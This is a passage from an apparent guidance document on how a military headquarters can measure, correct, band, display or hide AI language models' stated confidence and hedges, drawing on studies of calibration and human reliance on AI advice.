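The directive strongly discourages mixing the sets, and a report that mixes them must carry a disclaimer. The directive also separates likelihood from the analyst's confidence, which depends on the sources, the reasoning and the analyst's knowledge of the topic. An analyst can judge an attack unlikely and have high confidence in that judgement, but must not state the likelihood and the confidence in the same sentence. Analysts receive training in the standards every year, and each agency reviews its reports against them.

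A published table of what probability phrases mean does little for readers unless they see the relevant range as they read the phrase. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities each was meant to convey. With no guide, the readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. A link to the table, or a note shown under the mouse pointer, made little difference. When the range appeared in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", the overlap rose to 66%, which still left a good deal of disagreement even though the text stated the range.

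Official scales don't agree with one another either. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several, including NATO's, which puts "likely" at 60 to 90%. An event with a probability of 85% is "likely" to an officer who learned the NATO scale and "very likely" to one who learned Directive 203. A multinational headquarters may have officers trained on each scale even before it introduces a model.

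### Why a shared vocabulary isn't enough

The directive's official ranges for "likely" and "very likely" apply only when the writer has learned the directive and follows it. A model picks up its usage from a vast amount of text by people who never heard of the directive, so an analyst may be wrong to assume that the ranges apply to the model's output.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number on each of 11 probability words, with no surrounding sentence. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but generally gave them higher numbers, except for the fixed points "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". "Possible" got about 51, compared with 37 from people. In another test, each model chose a word for a given number and later turned that word back into a number. Most models came reasonably close to the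 original number, but a few models' results were indistinguishable from chance. The paper also cites earlier work in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. An analyst who asks a model to summarise a report might therefore get a summary that conveys more confidence than the report's author did.

A staff could paste the directive's table into the prompt, and GPT-5.4's score of 0.96 suggests that a strong model could follow it when translating a known probability. But the table can't correct a probability that is wrong. If a model states 90% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time, the table labels them "very likely" when they should be "likely". The official term may even make the error more harmful, because analysts have years of practice in taking it seriously.

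"High confidence" can also mislead. An analyst who follows the directive will take it as a comment on the evidence and reasoning, but a model may write it without assessing its sources at all.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how hedges affect people's decisions. The study used recordings of a puzzle in which a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 had to find it among 24 similar ones. The person couldn't see which piece the model had placed. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in the UK, who judged whether the model had chosen correctly and said whether they would accept the move or do something else, such as ask the model to verify. The model was right only about 36% of the time.

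Each participant saw one of five versions of the model's messages:

| Version | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

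With the original messages, people could not tell correct moves from wrong ones at all. A plain description of the piece helped a good deal, because they could compare it with the instruction. In the third version, the researchers, who knew the answers, added a hedge to about half of the wrong moves and to none of the correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%, and participants given this version decided about as well as those who could see the board.

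No real system can identify which of its moves are wrong, so in the fourth version the researchers added the same hedges wherever the model's separately elicited uncertainty was high. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on those correct moves but only from 57% to 41% on the wrong ones, and the smaller drop could be chance. About 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the hedges were placed hardly better than at random.

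Participants could not spot a misplaced hedge, because a hedge made the message sound far less confident whether the move was right or wrong. The fall from 87% to 49% rests on only 13 moves, and the researchers describe it without testing it statistically. But it suggests that misplaced hedges can do as much to make people reject good answers as well-placed hedges do to protect them from bad ones.

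These figures give a rough idea of how well aimed a hedge must be. Let *w* be the share of hedged answers that are wrong. A hedge cut acceptance by 25 points on wrong moves and 38 points on correct ones, so it does more good than harm if

$$25\,w\,C_{\text{accept}} > 38\,(1-w)\,C_{\text{reject}}$$

where *C*<sub>accept</sub> is the loss from accepting a wrong answer and *C*<sub>reject</sub> the loss from rejecting a right one. If the losses are equal, at least 60% of hedged answers must be wrong. For a model that errs on 10% of questions, that means errors must be six times as common among hedged answers as among all answers. If accepting an error costs ten times as much, 13% is enough, but at that price the staff should probably be checking most answers anyway. The exact thresholds would differ for other tasks and other readers.

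The models also rarely hedged without being prompted. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, general hedges made up less than 1% of each model's responses. When the models saw the pieces as images, they instead asked about a particular piece on 3.5% to 16.7% of turns. When hedges are that rare, an operator can learn almost nothing from an answer without one.

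### Tabulating hedges against accuracy

Staff can test hedges with the same questions, answer key and model version they use to test stated confidence. Most of the extra work is recording the hedging phrases.

1. **Ask as the staff will ask.** Include any instruction to hedge that the staff will use in daily work. Don't request a percentage in the same run unless they will do that too, because it may change the wording.
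2. **Record the phrase attached to the main claim.** If the answer is "six days, probably", write down "probably". If there is no hedge, write "none". Leave out words about the event itself, such as "rain is likely on Thursday" in a summary of a weather report.
3. **Keep the two judgements apart.** Whoever records the phrases shouldn't know which answers are right. A second person should record a sample, to show whether the rules are clear.
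4. **Group rare phrases before seeing the results.** "May", "might" and "possibly" could share a row. Liu and Cohan's minimum of ten uses is too few for measuring accuracy.
5. **Count the right answers in each row, separately for each task type,** and add the Wilson interval.
6. **Ask the operators what they think each phrase means.** Have them write down, without conferring, how many of 100 answers with that phrase they would expect to be right.

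Suppose a staff does this with 200 look-up questions and gets the following (invented) results:

| Phrase | Answers | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 129 | 86% | 80–91% |
| "Probably", "likely" | 30 | 24 | 80% | 63–90% |
| "May", "might", "possibly" | 20 | 11 | 55% | 34–74% |

The staff has no good evidence that "probably" distinguishes an answer's accuracy from that of unhedged answers, because its interval covers nearly the whole range for unhedged answers. Answers containing "may" are weaker, with 9 errors in 20, when 20 answers chosen at random would contain three or four. But 21 of the 36 errors are in answers with no hedge. The lesson for look-up questions would be to check every answer containing "may", ignore the word "probably", and keep spot-checking the rest.

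### When to tell operators to ignore hedges

Training should tell operators to ignore a model's hedges on a type of task if hedged answers are right about as often as unhedged ones and the test was large enough to show a useful difference. It should also tell them to ignore a phrase that marks weak answers on one type of task and strong answers on another, unless they can easily tell which type they are dealing with. If the model hedges too rarely for anyone to measure the difference, or the supplier has changed the model since the test, training should tell operators to ignore hedges until there is a new table.

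Operators can easily misunderstand an instruction to "ignore" hedges. An officer who deletes "probably" from "the bridge will probably take the tank transporters" is left with a flat statement, which sounds more certain than before. Operators must instead be told to base the amount of checking on the type of task and the consequences of a mistake, however the answer is worded. This may be hard to do in practice, since Poelitz and colleagues' participants reacted strongly to every hedge. If operators can't do it, the headquarters may do better to remove the hedges and show a tested band instead.

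Some cautious phrases, unlike "probably six days", deserve attention whatever the table shows, because they contain a fact that someone can check. If the model writes "six days, if the resupply arrives on Tuesday", an officer can ring the supply unit. If it writes "the order doesn't give a load limit", the officer can open the order.

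## Choosing which confidence cue operators see

Before operators train to use a confidence cue, a headquarters has to decide what their screens will show. It can show the model's confidence score unchanged, correct it first, reduce it to a few bands, or hide it.

The choice matters because people tend to follow a cue even when it is worthless. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time, about twice as often as unaided people in a pilot study. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice low confidence, and by 2 points when these labels were reversed.

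Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of label calibrated and the second miscalibrated, but the two actually differ in discrimination. The first kind always gives right advice higher confidence than wrong advice, and the second kind does the reverse. Every participant saw both kinds from the same simulated AI, 8 of the first and 7 of the second, so over the whole session the labels were almost useless for telling right advice from wrong. Participants still followed the labels. They abandoned correct answers for wrong advice more often when the advice was labeled high-confidence, and rejected right advice more often when it was labeled low-confidence. The two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles, which may explain part of these differences.

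### Showing the model's number unchanged

Showing operators the unaltered number takes no extra work and keeps all the detail the model provides, but there is little evidence that it helps. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people judge GPT-4o-mini's answers to eight hard medical questions, half of which the model had got wrong. People who saw the model's own uncertainty score for each answer were right 61.7% of the time, and those who saw no score were right 65.7% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, but the score didn't produce a large gain. It did make people less sure of their own answers. The researchers balanced the questions by level of uncertainty as well as by correctness, so the scores may have carried little information about which answers were right.

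A percentage also looks more exact than it is. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may trust a precise number too much even when the model is well calibrated on average. Asking for a number can increase overconfidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it used a numerical scale.

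A headquarters could justify showing the number unchanged if its own reliability tables had small gaps between confidence and accuracy in every band, for every task type, and if AUROC (the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one) were well above 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol would fail the first test because its top band had 98.4% average confidence and 81% accuracy.

### Correcting the number from local data

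The simplest correction replaces each stated value with the share of answers that proved right at that value. Sánchez's results for Claude Fable 5, with the full folder of documents, show how it works:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 81 | 72 | 89% | 89% |
| 80–89 | 26 | 17 | 65% | 71% |
| 60–79 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 71% |
| 0–59 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 17% |

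1. **Count the right answers in each band,** for one task type, model version and prompt.
2. **Look for bands that are out of order.** Here the 60–79 band did better than both bands above it, but on only five answers. Displaying 100% for those answers would be absurd.
3. **Merge neighbouring bands until the shares rise with stated confidence.** The 60–79 and 80–89 bands together have 22 right answers out of 31, or 71%. Statisticians call this procedure isotonic regression.
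4. **Put the corrected figures into the display software.** When the model gives 85%, the operator sees 71%. The software must also remove the 85% from the model's prose, or the operator will see both.
5. **Test the corrected figures on new questions** before relying on them.

The 71% has a 95% interval of 53 to 84%, and the true interval is wider because Sánchez asked each question three times. Showing operators "about 7 in 10" would be more honest than showing "71%".

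With few answers, a smooth curve may work better than separate bands. Platt scaling, a common method, uses

$$p_{\text{shown}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aL + b)}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the stated confidence and a computer chooses *a* and *b* to fit the test results. If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, a stated 90% becomes 77% and a stated 70% becomes 46%. A stated 100% needs a cap, such as 99%, because *L* would otherwise be infinite.

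Both methods can remove most of the miscalibration. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied isotonic regression to the stated confidence of three models on seven sets of questions. ECE fell in 19 of the 21 cases, including one drop from 0.55 to 0.02. In the other two, ECE was already below 0.02 and rose slightly, so teams whose model is already well calibrated should not adjust its stated confidence.

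Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that 50 examples were enough to improve calibration substantially on mathematics problems. They corrected the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words, not its stated confidence, so 50 is only a rough guide. Harder questions needed fewer examples because they exposed more of the confident errors that the correction has to learn from. Using a correction fitted to another model can be much worse than using none. In the same study, a correction fitted to a Qwen model raised a Llama model's ECE by at least 0.46 on the same questions.

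Correction can't improve discrimination, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested a small model, Gemma 3 1B, that had an ECE of 0.69 on school science questions. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.03, but the AUROC was still 0.52, little better than chance.

### Correcting inside the model

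Researchers can also change how a model arrives at its stated confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text) of three open models. A simple formula applied to the activations predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, but the model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to this prediction. They then adjusted the activations so that stated confidence matched the prediction more closely, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

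This method requires the model's weights and the ability to alter its activations as it runs. A headquarters that uses a commercial model over the internet has neither. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Even a staff with that access should try the simpler correction, Platt scaling, first. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared the two approaches on four combinations of model and question set, and Platt scaling had the lower ECE in all four. The stronger reason to work inside the model is that its activations may contain information about accuracy that its stated confidence lacks, which could improve discrimination.

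### Reducing the number to bands

Bands suit a cue that puts answers in roughly the right order but has unreliable values. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's predictions for the 87 open conjectures are a good example. Its five bands held too few problems to distinguish most neighbouring bands from each other, but they can be merged into two:

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved | 95% interval |
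|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 61 | 56% | 3 | 4.9% | 1.7–13.5% |
| 0.70 and above | 26 | 76% | 6 | 23.1% | 11.0–42.1% |

The bands differ by 18 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 37, so the slight overlap between their separate intervals doesn't show that they are equally good. A correct interval for the difference would be wider, because Khaitan and colleagues' nine solutions weren't all independent. Also, anyone who picks the 0.70 line after seeing the results may have picked the one that happens to make the cue look best. Testing the cue and the 0.70 line on new problems would settle both points.

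Reducing the model's dozens of confidence values to two bands lowers AUROC only from 0.714 to 0.705, so nearly all the useful information was in whether the value was above or below 0.70. A mathematician could see "3 of 61 solved" or "6 of 26 solved" beside each problem, which is more informative than "55%" or "76%" and makes the small sample obvious.

Bands discard useful information when differences in confidence within a band reflect real differences in accuracy. Staff can measure the loss by calculating AUROC with the full numbers and again with the bands. If AUROC falls by much more than it did here, they should add a band or show the corrected number.

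### One response for each band

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to find out what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them, and to turn them into suggestions for action where possible. Cockpit levels do this by tying each level to one response, and a headquarters can do the same for one kind of question. For routine look-ups with Fable 5, the rules might be:

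| Stated confidence | Share right | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 89% | Use the answer |
| 60–89 | 71% | Open the source document and check |
| Below 60 | 17% | Discard the answer and work from the source |

Whether to check depends on what a mistake would cost. If *p* is the share right in a band, and a check always finds the error, checking is worthwhile when

$$(1 - p)\,C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{check}}$$

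where *C*<sub>error</sub> is the loss from using a wrong answer and *C*<sub>check</sub> the cost of a check. If an error costs five times as much as a check, the staff should check any band in which more than 20% of answers are wrong. That excludes the top band, where 11% are wrong, and includes the other two. If an error costs 20 times as much, the limit falls to 5% and the staff should check everything.

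Unlike the colour of a cockpit warning, a confidence band contains no information about consequences. Engineers consider the consequences of a fault when they assign the colour, so a red warning calls for an immediate response whatever the fault. An 89% answer about the number of spare tyres and an 89% answer about a bridge's load limit belong in the same band, but only the first is safe to use unchecked. The headquarters therefore needs separate rules for separate kinds of decision, and for the most serious ones the rule will be to check regardless of the band.

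The manufacturer is also responsible for the cockpit's reliability. Under the rules above, about one in nine of the answers that officers use unchecked will be wrong, and no alert will mark the wrong ones. Someone should spot-check a random sample of top-band answers to catch errors and check whether the 89% accuracy still holds.

The top band's observed error rate is an estimate, so a careful staff would apply its limit to the highest plausible error rate instead. Shen uses a binomial upper bound for this. With 9 errors in 81 answers, the staff could be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 19%, if the answers were independent, which barely meets a 20% limit. To establish with the same confidence that the error rate is below 10%, the staff would need at least 29 answers with no errors, or 46 with one.

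When Shen applied a strict version of this test to 11 small models on two sets of questions, only 3 of the 22 combinations qualified at a 20% limit, and none did at 10%. Larger models would probably do better, but a staff should be prepared to find that no band is safe to use unchecked.

### Showing more confidence than the model has earned

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that the displayed confidence should sometimes be higher than the model's accuracy. People often give advice too little weight, even when the adviser is better than they are. A display that exaggerates the adviser's confidence may lead them to give the advice closer to the weight it deserves.

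The idea was tested on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities from photographs, detecting sarcasm, and guessing income from census data. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice and could then adjust their answer. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people. It was right about 80% of the time, and participants knew this. On their own they were right 64 to 73% of the time, but they changed their answer only about half the time they saw advice.

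The researchers used these results to build a model of how people respond to advice, then searched for the display that would produce the best final answers. For confidence above 50%, their formula has the same form as Platt scaling, but they chose *a* and *b* to improve people's decisions rather than to match the advice's accuracy. With *a* and *b* both set to 1, for example, 70% would become 86% and 90% would become 96%.

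New participants in the US then saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Accuracy improved more with the exaggerated confidence in nearly all the tasks. In the UK, the advantage was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The overall effect on accuracy was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from the two countries, although each task had only about 50 participants per country.

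This seems to contradict Fregosi and colleagues, who argue that distorted confidence could worsen over-reliance where the stakes are high. But the two experiments distorted confidence in different ways. The exaggerated display raised every figure without changing their order, so right answers still tended to have higher confidence. In the puzzles, the bad labels reversed the order. The results are compatible if order matters more to people than the exact values. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues that also fits this explanation. In that experiment, confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated.

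The case for exaggeration depends on conditions that a headquarters is unlikely to meet:

- **The advice must be better than the operator's judgement.** In simulations, the gain shrank from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 when it was 75% accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test experts, and an officer who knows the unit may be right more often than the model.
- **Operators must not find out.** Participants got no feedback on individual questions, and the researchers assumed that people's behaviour would stay the same over time. Officers who see "96%" answers fail one time in ten will start to discount the figure, and a reliability table would reveal the exaggeration on the first day of the course.
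- **The original confidence must leave room to exaggerate.** The advice in the experiment was roughly calibrated to begin with. A model that already averages 98% has almost no room.

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their display can mislead users, and write that the method isn't suitable for practical use. An officer is responsible for the decision and may pass a misleading figure on to a commander, who will use it to weigh risks the designers never considered. A headquarters that wants officers to rely more on a good model can instead tell them how the model's accuracy compares with their own, and set "use the answer" as the response for the model's best band. The explicit rule probably matters more, because knowing the accuracy wasn't enough to make participants in the experiment use the advice fully.

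Another honest alternative is to account for what the operator already knows. Suppose a model's 70% answers are right 90% of the time when the officer had independently reached the same conclusion, and 50% of the time otherwise. The 70% is correct on average but wrong in both situations. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) studied this with 703 people who guessed the colour of a card drawn from a partly visible pile. Each participant guessed before seeing an AI's confidence. In one version, the researchers adjusted the AI's figure using past results for people with similar confidence in their own guess. This raised the share of best possible guesses by about 2 points. To get this small gain, a staff would have to record each officer's own estimate before showing the model's answer. They would also need many more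 test results to fill the larger table.

### When to show no confidence cue

A headquarters should hide the cue if any of the following holds.

If a reasonably large test gives an AUROC close to 0.5, the cue doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and neither correction nor banding will help. This can happen even when the model is highly accurate. Shen found that Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the science questions right, but with an AUROC of 0.51. In such cases, the staff should tell operators the overall accuracy for that type of task and leave individual answers unmarked.

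**The mix of tasks keeps changing.** Shen used science questions to set thresholds meant to keep errors below 20%, then applied them to questions about common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points. If officers move between look-ups, forecasts and enemy intentions from one hour to the next, and the software can't tell which type a question is, the confidence figure on the screen will often come from the wrong table.

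If the supplier changes the model faster than the staff can test it, the old confidence bands should come off the screen until a new test is complete.

If mistakes are so serious that every answer needs checking, no confidence band would change what the operator does, and a high figure can only tempt people to skip the check.

Confidence cues may not improve decisions if operators can't do better than the AI on the doubtful answers. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which confidence scores led people to accept more of the confident recommendations and fewer of the doubtful ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A low-confidence band is useful only if the operator has a source to check or an expert to ask.

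**A confidence cue can lead people to check less.** Villavicencio and colleagues tested one display that broke each answer into a diagram of claims, each with its own uncertainty score. People who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and their answers were no more accurate.

The last two problems depend on the operators, so they won't appear in a reliability table. To find them, the staff can show one group of officers the cue, give another group the same answers without it, and compare how many wrong answers each group accepts and how many right ones it rejects. If the cue doesn't improve these results, it should stay hidden.

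Hiding the cue also means removing percentages from the model's prose, since an officer will notice "I'm 95% sure" even in the middle of a paragraph. The software should still record the number without showing it, so staff can test it again after the next update.

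## Teaching operators to correct for miscalibrated confidence

A headquarters that runs its own software can correct a model's confidence figure before anyone sees it. One that uses a supplier's chat window usually can't, so its officers have to remember, for example, that "90%" means something closer to 70%. An instructor can tell them how far off the figure is or have them practise on marked answers until they work it out themselves. Researchers have tried both, with results that seem to conflict.

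### Telling people that an AI is overconfident

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with 252 people in total. Participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and could then change their own answer. The AI was a script that gave the right city 70% of the time. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI's confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

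Participants practised on ten photographs before a test of 30. In the first experiment, they got no feedback on their practice answers. In the second, they first read a statement that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They then learned after each practice photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end how accurate the AI had been. Participants in both experiments got no feedback during the test.

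| AI's average confidence | Help in practice | Noticed miscalibration | Switched to AI's answer | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 29% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 60% | Statement and feedback | 76% | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% | None | – | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 70% | Statement and feedback | – | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
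| 80% | None | 26% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 80% | Statement and feedback | 74% | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

The columns count different things, so the useful comparisons are within a column, between rows. The under-reliance rate, for example, seems to include right answers that participants had already reached by themselves, which is why it looks so high.

Without help, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed the problem, slightly fewer than would be expected from guessing among the three options. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right. With the statement and feedback, 74% noticed, and over-reliance fell from 41% to 32%. But under-reliance rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy barely changed. It remained well below the gain of about 12 points from an equally accurate AI with well-calibrated confidence.

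These participants corrected too much. People with the calibrated AI switched to its answer 57 to 59% of the time, which is a rough benchmark for how often people should switch. Those with the overconfident AI switched 70% of the time before they knew about the problem and 46% afterwards, a much larger change than they needed to make. If the AI's "80%" really means 70%, knowing this should change a person's choice only when their own confidence is between 70% and 80%. For example, they should still take the AI's answer when they are 60% sure of their own, and keep their own when they are 90% sure.

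The problem seems to have been that people who learned the percentage was wrong concluded that the answers were worse too. In the survey between practice and test, trust in the overconfident AI's answers was 5.2 on a seven-point scale without help and 4.4 with it, although the AI was right 70% of the time in both experiments. With the calibrated AI, the same kind of help left trust almost unchanged.

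The wording may have encouraged this. The statement about the overconfident AI used an example of 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, a gap twice as large as the real one. Anyone who took 20 points off "80%" would have got 60%, below the 65% that people achieved alone, and would have had good reason to ignore the AI. But the wording can't be the whole explanation. People with the underconfident AI read an example in which 70% confidence went with 90% accuracy, which should have made them much more willing to accept its answers, yet they rejected correct answers about as often as before.

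The comparison has two weaknesses. Li and colleagues assigned people at random to the three AIs, but the groups with and without help came from separate experiments. Participants also got the statement and the feedback together, so we can't tell which one made them more suspicious.

### Practising on marked answers

In a later experiment, people learned to correct an overconfident AI without being told anything about it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people watch a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI then named the most common colour and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant said whether the AI was right and found out at once. The median participant finished the 50 trials in about nine minutes.

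The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so the animation contained no clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants could beat chance only by learning what its confidence figures meant. Each person met one of four patterns of confidence:

| Pattern | Judged correctly, trials 1–10 | Judged correctly, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (centred on 50%) | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
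| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher figures on wrong answers) | 42% | 69% |

Participants using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers. They learned to make fewer errors of both kinds, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, whereas Li and colleagues' participants reduced one kind but increased the other.

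In the reversed group, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers correctly. By the end, the non-learners mostly ignored the confidence figures, which is at least safer than following a cue that points the wrong way.

### What the learners changed

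Li and Steyvers describe each participant's reading of the AI with two numbers. If *c* is the stated confidence and *v* is the accuracy that the participant believes it represents, then

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept *b* is baseline trust. Raising it makes the participant more inclined to believe the AI at every confidence level. The slope *w* is sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence. If *w* is zero, the participant treats all confidence levels alike, and if *w* is negative, the participant takes high confidence as a bad sign. If *b* is 0 and *w* is 1, the participant takes the stated confidence at face value. Platt scaling uses the same curve, so the participant is doing mentally what correction software would do to the stated confidence before displaying it.

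Participants began with an average *b* of about 0.60 and *w* of about 0.69. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, *b* had dropped to −1.9 and *w* had risen to about 2.8. A person with these later values reads "60%" as 32%, because the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is 0.405, and multiplying that by 2.8 and subtracting 1.9 gives −0.76, the log odds of 32%. For "80%", the logarithm is 1.386 and the result is 1.98, so the person reads it as 88%.

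The last column below follows from the distributions that Li and Steyvers used to generate the figures:

| Stated confidence | Reading at the start | Reading after 50 trials | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 26% |
| 80% | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | almost 100% |

This AI was overconfident by about 19 points on average, but its "80%" answers were right more than 80% of the time, so a rule such as "take 20 points off" would have been wrong for those answers. Participants did better than that rule by treating low figures as much lower and high figures as slightly higher. They still trusted answers marked 70% far too much, probably because they saw so few of them, on average only about three of the 50.

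The learning rule is simple. After each answer, let *g* be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The participant's error is δ = *g* − *v*, and both numbers move in proportion to it:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,\delta, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates α<sub>b</sub> and α<sub>w</sub> set how much *b* and *w* change after each answer, and they differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose someone with the starting values sees a wrong answer marked 80%. They had read the 80% as 83%, so δ is −0.83. The overconfident group's average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*, so *b* falls to 0.22 and *w* to 0.63. This person now reads "80%" as 75% and "60%" as 62%.

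If the next answer is marked 90% and is correct, the rates are 0.29 and 0.55. *b* barely moves, to 0.27, but *w* rises to 0.83, so "80%" goes back up to 81% and "60%" only to 65%. The confident mistake lowered trust at every confidence level, and the confident success then widened the gap between high and low levels. Practice therefore has to include plenty of confident successes as well as confident mistakes, because showing only the mistakes mostly teaches people to lower *b*.

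With the underconfident AI, by contrast, baseline trust changed most after right answers. In the reversed group, the people who learned changed *w* far more after each wrong answer than the others did, at an average rate of 0.50 compared with 0.015.

The formula reproduced participants' decisions on about 75% of trials, so it describes how people generally learn better than it predicts what an individual officer will do. It also covers only one short session, and Li and Steyvers did not test whether participants remembered the correction a week later or could apply it to a different task.

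### Why practice worked with the dots

The dots experiment gave people an unusually strong cue. An ideal observer who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and the AUROC of the underlying figures works out to more than 0.99. With a cue that strong, a participant needs only a few examples at each level to see that "60%" means wrong and "80%" means right. The stated confidence of the four real models in the ultrasound cases described earlier was a much weaker cue, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.72.

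Claude Fable 5's results on the full folder of documents show roughly what the same training could achieve with a real model. The model answered 95 of 118 questions correctly, so an officer who accepted every answer would be correct 81% of the time. An officer who had learned the reliability table perfectly would reject only the six answers with confidence below 60%, and would be correct 84% of the time. That is a gain of three points, compared with 32 points in the dots experiment. The officer would benefit much more from using the table to choose which answers to check, so practice should include a "check" option as well as "accept" and "reject".

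In the photograph task, the script fixed the AI's average confidence and let individual figures vary by up to 15 points either way. The figures may have carried little information about which answers were right. If so, even participants who corrected them perfectly would have learned only how much to trust the AI in general.

The amount and timing of feedback also differed. Participants in the dots task got feedback on all 50 trials, including the last ten, which the 87% comes from. Li and colleagues gave feedback on ten photographs and then measured performance on 30 without it.

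Participants' own judgement may matter most. Those watching the dots had no information except the AI's figure, so they only had to find the level at which to start believing it. Those with photographs also had their own answer and some sense of how sure they were, which they had to weigh against the AI's. Doing so helped people with the calibrated AI gain 12 points and reach roughly 77%, better than either they or the AI could manage alone. Staff officers need this skill, which is harder than finding a cut-off.

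Another experiment, reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. An officer who sees "95%" before thinking about the bridge may then feel surer about agreeing with the model and mistake that feeling for independent confirmation. In practice sessions, officers should write down their own answer and how sure they are of it before the model's answer appears.

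### How many answers it takes to notice a ten-point gap

Even a person with a perfect memory would have trouble learning from experience that Li and colleagues' AI was overconfident. In the practice phase, it got seven of ten photographs right with an average confidence of 80%. An AI that was right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the time.

Fifty answers are too few to establish reliably whether an AI that states 80% confidence is overconfident. If the AI is right 70% of the time, its score will fall between about 57% and 83% in 95% of 50-answer runs. In 22% of runs, it will get 38 or more right, and an operator who sees that accuracy of at least 76% might reasonably conclude that "80%" was fair.

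A careful operator who tracks an AI's accuracy might call it overconfident only after a result that a calibrated AI would produce, say, less than 2.5% of the time. For a set of 50 answers given at 80% confidence, that means 33 or fewer correct. An AI that is right 70% of the time would score that low in only about 32% of such sets, so about two in three operators using this rule would miss its overconfidence.

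To have an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence by this standard, an operator needs roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{s(1-s)} + 0.84\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{s-a}\right)^2$$

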